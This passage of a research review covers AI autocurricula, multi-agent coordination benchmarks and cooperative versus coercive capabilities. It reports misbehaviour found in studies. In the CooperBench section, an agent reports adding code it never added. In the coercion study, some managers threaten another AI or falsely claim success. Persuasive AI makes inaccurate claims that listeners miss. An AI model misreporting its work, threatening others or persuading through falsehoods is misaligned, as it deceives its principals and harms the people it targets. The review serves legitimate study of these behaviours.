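An autocurriculum can also lead agents through the same strategies repeatedly. Take the zero-sum game in which Birch wins a customer if both vans are on the same street, and Ash wins if they are not. If both start on the High Street, Ash moves to Mill Lane, Birch follows, Ash moves back and Birch follows again. After four moves they are where they began, and once both agents can drive to both streets they learn nothing more. Agents that forget old strategies can also repeat them in more complex games, so programs that learn by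 *self-play*, or playing against copies of themselves, often practise against many earlier versions too.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone are enough, because other animals have them too. They suggest that humans differ in having a long cultural memory, which lets each innovation build on earlier ones.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, apply the argument to models that learn from huge collections of human data. They expect progress to depend less on absorbing existing data and more on generating new data. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. An agent that learns by trial and error generates its own data. In a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions, but other agents would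 keep its world changing.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues look to biology for interactions that could sustain innovations that keep building on one another. Competition for food pushes animals to use neglected resources, arms races make both predators and prey faster, and lasting relationships reward cooperation, copying and cheating. Sometimes individuals become so interdependent that they form a larger one, as cells did in the first animals. But each process can stall. Copying can crowd out innovation when innovating takes a lot of effort, and the parts of a larger individual tend to become simpler, because clever parts are harder to control. The researchers therefore propose combining all these processes. They accept that current multi-agent methods do not produce innovations that keep building on one another, so they are arguing for a research programme and do not yet have a working example.

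### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on autocurricula, which OpenAI ran. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents learned to use the objects even though they got no reward for doing so.

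| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| 110–130 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then "surf" the box to the shelter |
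| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Surfing worked because the simulation let agents push themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Just reaching the ramp-locking stage took 31.7 billion time steps and 34 hours of training. The researchers also had to vary the layout, since fewer strategies appeared when the games were more alike.

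This is good evidence that agents can set each other problems that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence that they can keep learning indefinitely, because Baker and colleagues did not expect this environment to produce a seventh strategy.

The agents' skills also transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, such as locking boxes in an order they had to discover. They did slightly worse than the agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. They were also slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around an object than agents that started from scratch, although hiders had built shelters in the original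 game. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to that game for the agents to reuse them.

### Language models that play themselves

Language models have much more to transfer because they have already learned from human text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a trading game. The winner of each game got a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The training method corrected for advantages such as moving first, and without this correction the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

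Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
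| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained little.

The choice of opponent mattered, as the theory of autocurricula predicts. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed. A model that trained against a fixed opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent of them, but it improved less on the tests than models that trained against themselves, which kept winning about half their games.

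However, training on the poker game alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. A game with three cards cannot supply an endless series of new challenges, so the gain probably came from the model making more use of methods it had already learned from text, such as working through a problem case by case. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the mathematical solutions that Liu and colleagues analysed.

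When Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base for *Stratagem*, the average gain on the same eight tests was about 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Around half of the smaller gain came from a single test. The true gain could be higher, because Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and some of the tests are so short that one more correct answer adds over three points. Their own method gained about 10 points, but it uses GPT-4 to reward abstract reasoning during the games, so the model does not learn from self-play alone.

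*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether games have any special value as training material compared with ordinary reasoning problems. The researchers had a larger model play games or solve reasoning problems, and trained smaller models to imitate equal amounts of each. They also had language models write 26 new games. The models that had imitated play on the full set of games then went on to self-play. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

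| Model | Before | Imitating SPIRAL's games | Imitating ordinary problem-solving | Imitating old and new games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. SPIRAL's games were about as useful as ordinary problems for three of the models but did not help Mistral-Nemo. The larger set of games worked better. Training on it improved Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics more than training on a set of ordinary problems, 43 per cent of which were competition mathematics.

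Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while holding the number of examples constant, also raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. This supports Leibo and colleagues' claim that agents need many environments, but here language models solved the "problem problem" by designing games, and the new challenges did not come from interaction between the players.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests, after training Qwen3-4B-Base on ranked moves and their consequences. It also concludes that transfer depends on the model. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Qwen models, so it may not generalise to other models.

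Even a real gain may not mean that a model can solve problems that were previously beyond it. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied two models that had improved by setting themselves programming problems and solving them. These models beat their original versions when each had a few attempts at a test problem, but when each had many attempts, the originals did at least as well. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 50 per cent makes it far more useful, but does not extend the range of problems it can solve.

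Chae and colleagues argue that this form of self-play can't take a model beyond what it could already do. Self-play in general has no such limit, at least in board games. AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, makes sacrifices that surprise human experts.

### The route AI has taken so far

The strongest AI systems of 2026 were developed mainly through pretraining on human text and reinforcement learning on tasks, not through agents training one another from scratch. Very general abilities therefore do not require multi-agent training. It is less clear whether such training could also produce them, because the experiments described here were tiny by comparison.

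Supporters of the social path can reply that human text already records social learning. A model that learns from a textbook learns the results of centuries of teaching, argument and rivalry, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that human cultural evolution generated the data today's models learn from. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' view that children acquire many of their abilities through culture. On this account, AI did take the social path, through interactions among people rather than among AI agents.

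This reply is plausible, but it is no reason to think AI agents must now interact with one another. Text also records what people have learned from nature. In the double-slit experiment, for example, the surprising data came from light, although it took a community of physicists to make sense of them.

There is some direct evidence that human text and self-play work better together. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), one model played two roles. A challenger wrote questions based on a document, and a reasoner tried to answer them without seeing the document. The challenger's reward was highest when the reasoner was right about half the time, which encouraged difficult but solvable questions. An early reasoner's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent against later versions of the challenger, while the success rate on an early challenger's questions rose from 55 to 85 per cent with later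 versions of the reasoner.

This autocurriculum raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 35.8 to 44.9, more than self-play without documents did. The researchers argue that without outside text, mistakes in the questions and answers accumulate, and that neither role knows anything the other doesn't.

Another reply is that self-play is now part of training. The experiments show that it can improve a model after pretraining, but they used small models and don't show how much it contributed to the strongest systems. Its contribution was modest in Li and colleagues' comparison, which separates self-play from imitation.

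### What competition teaches

If training agents together raises general capability, then research on social skill is also research on general capability. The two could still be measured separately, since finding joint gains is a different task from solving equations. But a developer might be unable to train an agent to bargain better without also making it better at mathematics, which matters to anyone funding work on cooperative skill to reduce risk.

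What agents learn about each other depends on the game. Hide-and-seek taught them teamwork. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. But the hiders worked together to keep tools away from the other team, so they learned to exclude others as well as to cooperate.

All three of SPIRAL's games are zero-sum. Even the trading game ends with a winner and a loser, so two traders can never both earn a reward for a good deal. After training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 84 per cent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash in the game Truth and Deception, up from 50 per cent. Some of that increase may just come from learning how to play games in text, since the untrained model had won only 0.2 per cent of matches in a simple dice game.

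A model that wins such games may still have become less willing to cooperate when cooperation would benefit it. Piche and colleagues' experiments give some reason for concern, because rewarding models only for their own payoffs in mixed-motive games weakened the cooperative habits they started with. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund SPIRAL, and Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as a next step. Such games could give agents practice at problems like the couriers' rota, where keeping an agreement going creates the next challenge.

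## Whether AI agents cooperate better as they become more capable

Developers would have less need to train agents on cooperative games if agents learned to cooperate by becoming more capable. Researchers can test this on existing models, but the answer may depend on the kind of cooperation problem. Agents that share a goal can fail for different reasons than agents tempted to free-ride or agents that disagree about how to split a gain. "More capable" can mean a stronger model or the same model with more time to reason, and the two do not always have the same effect on cooperation.

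### Two agents, one program

The clearest evidence about agents with compatible goals comes from *CooperBench*, in which Khatua and colleagues had pairs of coding agents add two features to one program. Both agents ran on the same model, and each worked on its own copy of the code. The table shows the percentage of 652 tasks completed in January 2026 by these pairs and by a single agent that added both features.

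| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 |

The two models that did best alone also did best in pairs, so in one sense cooperation improved with capability. But they scored about 20 percentage points lower in pairs than alone, while the weakest model's score alone was already so low that it could hardly fall. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

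In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working in pairs, so poor coding does not explain all of the failures. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints completed nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents.

On 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the agents' chances of success are independent, a 69 per cent success rate for two agents implies that each does its part 83 per cent of the time. Three such agents would then succeed 57 per cent of the time and four 47 per cent, both higher than the observed rates.

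Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42 per cent).** One agent had heard the other's plan but worked as if the other's code would not exist.
- **Broken commitments (32 per cent).** In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check.
- **Poor communication (26 per cent).** In one run, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

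Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. One agent warned that the code would clash if its partner added the same section, and the partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway.

Planning early helped agents avoid clashing edits, which occurred 29 per cent of the time when they sent a plan in their first message, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. In one failed run, however, the agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

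### Has the gap closed?

The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports results for GPT-5.5 from May. A single agent completed 56 per cent of the tasks, a pair completed 51 per cent, and a pair in which one agent led and merged the work completed 61 per cent. These pairs could fetch each other's code, which the pairs in January could not, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

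The new tools also caused a new kind of failure. In 32 per cent of the pairs without a leader, both agents submitted identical code, because they had copied from each other until only one feature was left. The teams with a leader depended heavily on their shared notes, completing 31 of 50 tasks with them but only 15 of 46 without. In another report on the site, CooperBench (2026), the led team outscored a single agent by only 2 points on a sample of 50 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

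Dividing roles does not always help either. *TeamBench* (2026) separates agents into a planner, a worker and a checker. The checkers approved 49 per cent of the submissions that failed the final tests, and teams had higher average partial scores without them.

A harder test from November 2026 shows a much larger gap. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose principals make separate requests. For example, if one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order, their agents may both rewrite the same line, producing versions that work alone but not together. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. The first column of results covers requests that require conflicting edits to the same code,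 and the second covers requests where the two pieces of code have to work together.

| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents at once, with the best message system | 32 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, each also given the other's request | 56 | 83 |

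The 16 per cent figure provides little evidence about cooperative skill, because the agents had no chance to use any and Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks whose separate solutions do not combine. The 32 per cent figure is more informative, because those agents could message each other to ask what the other was doing. They still succeeded only about half as often as a single agent. Agents that started with both requests did nearly as well as a single agent, so the others failed mostly because they did not get the information they needed or did not act on it in time.

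Better individual work did not solve the problem. When the researchers let agents check their code against the hidden tests, a single agent's success rate on conflicting edits rose from 62 to 98 per cent. For two agents that were unaware of each other and each had the tests for its own request, the rate rose only from 16 to 38 per cent.

The researchers found a similar gap in six set-ups that used three other models. Set-ups that did better alone usually also did better in pairs that could exchange messages. For one message system, the correlation was 0.86 on conflicting edits. As in January, more capable set-ups tended to cooperate better, but working in a pair still lowered performance.

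### Coordination beyond code

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, scored ordinary ability and coordination separately. Three copies of a model play as a team in a survival game where agents gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to finish a job soon after another starts it. Each score is a percentage of the maximum reward.

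At the hardest setting, scores on ordinary tasks and on coordination correlate at 0.71 across 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on both, with 13.8 for ordinary tasks and 17.5 for coordination. GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks with 11.8 but scored only 4.2 on coordination, less than half the score of the far smaller Gemma 4 26B. Without GPT-5.4, the correlation rises to 0.94. General capability therefore predicts coordination quite well, but a developer who relied on it could badly misjudge a particular model.

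More reasoning improved coordination. Cutting Gemini's reasoning to the minimum lowered its coordination score from 17.5 to 9.7 and its ordinary score from 13.8 to 10.3. Turning off reasoning in Gemma 4 31B also lowered both scores. These comparisons are more convincing than comparisons between models because only the amount of reasoning changed.

Stronger models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on physical tasks, the average success rate fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while a small model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9 to 7.7 per cent.

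### Reasoning and free-riding

In social dilemmas, where each agent gains by letting others bear the cost, early results suggested the opposite. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment in which models played a public-goods game once in a group of four. The experimenters doubled the pot, as in the experiment from Namibia, but each player had to give all its points or none. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

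| Model without reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 per cent of the time instead of 96 per cent. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as the length of its reasoning.

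A selfish player should keep its points in a one-off game, but may earn more by sharing them in a repeated one. In Li and Shirado's ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned only 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. However, the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may not have accounted for the possibility that generosity could earn it more points later.

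Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could see what had happened in recent ones. In each round, every agent could contribute up to 20 tokens and join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Four models not specially trained to reason contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

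Results for a single model complicate this story:

| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

With more reasoning, agents contributed more, the opposite of the difference between models, but earned less. At the high setting, they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed. They used more punishments relative to rewards, which may explain the loss, since each punishment cost the punisher one token and its target three. A model can therefore look more cooperative when judged by its contributions while producing less joint gain.

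In later work, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they used reasoning. The older GPT-4o was the exception and cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But when mediators or binding contracts were available, GPT-4o earned the least of the six models.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. This selection increased cooperation only when the rules rewarded it. On a scale where 1 is full cooperation, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated play but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any added rules.

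Newer reasoning models also cooperate far more with some partners than with others. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. Models without reasoning showed the same tendency less strongly. In a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the others sometimes failed to identify cooperation as the best choice.

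Even in a social dilemma, cooperating can require some competence. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 tonnes remain after the first month and 20 after the second, and in the third month there are too few fish for all of them. Agents that wanted to preserve the fish could still deplete them by miscalculating how much they can take.

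GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models shared a resource of this kind, seems to have exposed such failures. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. This was early evidence that stronger models cooperate better. It doesn't contradict the results from public-goods games, because contributing to a pot only requires handing over points, whereas a fishing agent has to work out how much it can safely take.

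### Dividing the gains

It is harder to tell whether stronger models bargain better, because these comparisons cover only parts of a negotiation. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Li and Shirado measured the smallest share that each model would accept. It fell from 10 per cent for GPT-4o to 7 per cent for o1, but rose from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

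Neither accepting low offers nor holding out for higher ones is clearly more skilful. An agent that accepts an offer of 7 per cent secures a joint gain that a stricter agent would lose. But if proposers know it will accept so little, they have no reason to offer more, and its principal will do badly over many deals.

The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments come closer to real bargaining, since players proposed terms and voted on them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A player could score above 1 because contracts moved points between players, so some of Gemini's score may have come from its partners. The paper describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice". These scores combine skill at finding a deal with skill at getting the larger share, and they do not follow any obvious order of capability.

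Contracts can also be too complicated for weaker models. Repetition, reputation and mediators solved the Stag Hunt for all six models, but GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model still had trouble with it when they could sign contracts.

### What else differs between the models

Most of these studies compare models that differ in much more than capability. For example, OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, and that training may have changed its dispositions as well as its reasoning. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model avoids this problem, but the results differ by model. More reasoning made GPT-4o contribute much less, Claude 3.7 slightly less and o3-mini more.

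The instructions also differ, as Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. In a one-off dilemma, a model told to maximise its own points will defect more reliably if it is better at following instructions. Its lower rate of cooperation would then indicate greater capability and better alignment with its principal.

In many of the experiments, copies of one model play together. Copies may share habits that make them easy to predict, an advantage they would lose with different models. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams, and all of them coordinated worse than their members had with copies of themselves, by 3.3 points on average. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks, so weaker members do not explain the drop.

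Measures of capability are also crude. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* measured capability using rankings of which chatbot's answers people prefer, which is not the same as the ability to plan or keep track of information. Its correlation of only 0.16 is based on eight models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

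### A test that could settle the matter

A better experiment would use several families of models, each in perhaps five sizes, and give every model the same training after pretraining. Models within a family would then differ mainly in size. The researchers would vary the amount of reasoning separately.

Every model would play with the same unfamiliar partners, including models from other families, people, and simple programs that reciprocate cooperation or exploit it, so its score would not depend on whether it was paired with a helpful copy of itself. The problems would also have to be new, since the Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in the models' training data.

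The experiment would need separate sets of coordination problems, social dilemmas and negotiations. A single agent with all the information would first attempt each coordination problem, and the researchers would use only problems whose parts each agent could do alone. In the dilemmas and negotiations, they would check that the model understood the rules and could work out the payoffs. Each model would play once when told to serve its own principal and once when told to maximise the joint gain. A model that did well only when told to maximise the joint gain would have the skill to achieve joint gains but not the inclination to use it when serving one side. The researchers would record the total gain and the principal's share separately.

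They would also need many runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found that set-ups that should have performed equally well differed by −3 to +18 percentage points across two sets of runs. An experiment needs about 1,600 independent runs of each set-up to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between success rates near 50 per cent.

If cooperation comes with general capability, larger models should lose less performance when working with unfamiliar partners, and the loss should approach zero as they master the individual tasks. If cooperation is a separate skill, the loss should persist even among models that do their own parts almost perfectly, and training a model specifically to cooperate should reduce the loss without making the model much better at working alone.

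The answer could still differ between the three kinds of problem. For example, larger models might stop overwriting each other's code but still lose good deals by holding out for a bigger share. Developers could then rely on general progress to improve coordination and concentrate on bargaining.

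## Whether cooperative capabilities can be advanced ahead of coercive ones

When an agent learns to bargain, it learns what others will accept, and it may also learn what to threaten them with. Dafoe and colleagues use *coercion* to mean getting something from someone through threats or force. Some funders of cooperative AI therefore aim for *differential progress*, which means choosing research that helps cooperation more than it helps coercion.

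### The order of inventions

The idea of advancing some technologies ahead of others is older than cooperative AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that for the most dangerous inventions a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

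If agents capable of ruinous threats arrive in 2030 and reliable defences against them arrive in 2033, people will be exposed for three years. Bringing the defences forward by two years cuts this to one year, but bringing both forward by two years leaves it at three. For this reason, Bostrom calls advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless responsible countries make them. By this standard, research that improved promises and threats equally would not make anyone safer, though it might have other benefits.

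In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Dafoe, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and charitable funders to advance technologies that make another technology safer, defend against it or replace it. This works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, which they think is sometimes possible. Their co-author Anders Sandberg adds in *Differential Technology Development* that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many parties are involved. The code that turns a language model into a negotiator fits this description well, so a funder can probably do more by speeding up safe research than by trying to stop the rest.

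### Defining a skill by its results

In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar run by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Clifton and Martin (2022) argued that the foundation should improve skills that robustly raise social welfare, and not those that are "dangerously dual-use". They said the foundation would need a rigorous way to define and measure cooperative intelligence to know whether it was succeeding, and they presented early work on one.

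The Cooperative AI Foundation refers to this seminar in its statement of aims and describes cooperative capabilities as those that "lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments". This definition is narrower than the usual one. The ability to make binding promises is usually considered a cooperative capability because it helps agents reach joint gains, but it meets the foundation's definition only if its overall effect on social welfare is good in many environments.

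Under the narrower definition, a funder can't count every improvement in agents' social skills as a success. For example, skill at fixing prices helps two courier firms reach a joint gain, but it doesn't qualify if the welfare function includes their customers.

Under this definition, nobody can tell whether an agent has a cooperative capability by studying the agent alone. Suppose the ability to make commitments raises welfare by 2 points when agents use it to trade and lowers it by 3 when they use it to threaten. It raises welfare on average only if trades make up more than 60 per cent of its uses. The same agent would therefore have a cooperative capability among people who mostly trade and a harmful one among extortionists. A funder would have to predict where people will use the skill and decide whose welfare counts. The definition also makes it trivially true that cooperative capabilities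 are good for society, so it cannot help test whether better cooperators would do more good than harm.

Smith and colleagues designed most of their contest's scenarios so that agents could do well only by finding joint gains. In such scenarios, almost any skill that raises an agent's score will look cooperative. The best agents stood out for their persuasion, but this does not show that persuasion would favour cooperation in other settings.

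### Four capabilities and their coercive uses

Dafoe and colleagues recognised that all four capabilities on their list have harmful uses, and asked whether some forms of them favour cooperation.

| Capability | Cooperative use | Coercive use | Form that may favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Finding a trade that suits both sides | Finding a weakness to exploit | None suggested |
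| Communication | Sharing information honestly | Making lies sound honest | Talk that listeners can ignore; hardware that verifies what an agent observed |
| Commitment | Credible promises | Credible threats | Contracts that all parties must sign |
| Institutions | Rules that reward cooperation | Rules that enforce obedience or serve a few | Reputation systems and trusted mediators |

Understanding is the hardest cooperative capability to separate from coercive ones. If Ash's agent has data on which days Birch carries frozen food, it can offer Birch the early slot on those days. The same data also shows when blocking the bay would hurt Birch most.

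Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at one kind of communication, *cheap talk*, probably favours cooperation because the recipient can ignore messages that do not benefit it. Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and do not directly change anyone's payoff. Suppose Ash offers Birch a share in a warehouse. The share is worth 4 to Birch if the warehouse stays dry and −6 if it floods, and each is equally likely. With no other information, Birch expects to lose 1 on average and refuses. If Ash reports honestly which warehouses will stay dry, Birch can accept only those and gain an average of 2 per offer. If Ash always says "dry", Birch can ignore the message and get 0, the same as with no message.

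The argument works if Birch can tell which kind of speaker Ash is. If Birch trusts a dishonest Ash, it expects to lose 1. The argument also applies only to the listener. When Ash and Birch use cheap talk to agree on a high price, their customers never see the messages, so they can't protect themselves by ignoring them.

A similar argument applies to contracts. In the alley game, both vans get 1 if both reverse. If Ash binds itself to driving on, Birch has to reverse and gets only 0.5. Birch would not sign a contract with that result if it could refuse and still get 1, so a commitment that needs both signatures is harder to use against either party. But if Ash has already bound itself to driving on, Birch gets 0.5 even if it refuses to sign, so the power to refuse no longer protects it. Contracts therefore favour cooperation most where one-sided commitments are difficult, and requiring signatures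 does not protect people who are not asked to sign.

Institutions that help people cooperate can also help them cooperate in doing harm. Dafoe and colleagues point out that criminals who trade on hidden websites also rely on reputation systems. A court can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but software that enforces agreements automatically might enforce it.

Removing every coercive skill would be undesirable even if it were possible. A legal contract works because each party accepts that it will be punished for a breach, and many groups sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. Training may also make cooperative and coercive skills hard to separate, since one way to teach cooperation within groups is to have the groups compete.

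Developers could instead leave the skills in place and train agents not to misuse them. Dafoe and colleagues asked for tests of AI agents' coercive dispositions, and Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes one. A model manages another AI that refuses to do a task, and the researchers record whether the manager threatens it or lies about the result. The results differed clearly between developers, and Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor falsely reported success. However, the test measures what models do unprompted, not how well they could coerce someone if their principal told them to.

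### Persuasion without a joint gain

In the Concordia contest, an agent that persuaded its friends to meet at an open pub helped all of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in a setting where being persuaded had no built-in benefit. In most of the experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

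| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for their preparation time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

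The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiment is strong evidence that volume and speed matter, because the researchers changed them directly. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims explains the effect, because the slower messages also differed in other ways.

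Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Listeners were free to ignore the AI, but they apparently couldn't tell when they should. This weakens the case that cheap talk favours cooperation, because a skill that works about equally well with true and false claims does not favour honest users.

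The AI also got people to act. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. This may have been a good use of persuasion, but the same skill could raise money for a fraudulent charity.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. One conversation may therefore have little lasting effect on opinions, but it can be enough to secure a donation or a signature on a contract.

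### Would more cooperative skill be good overall?

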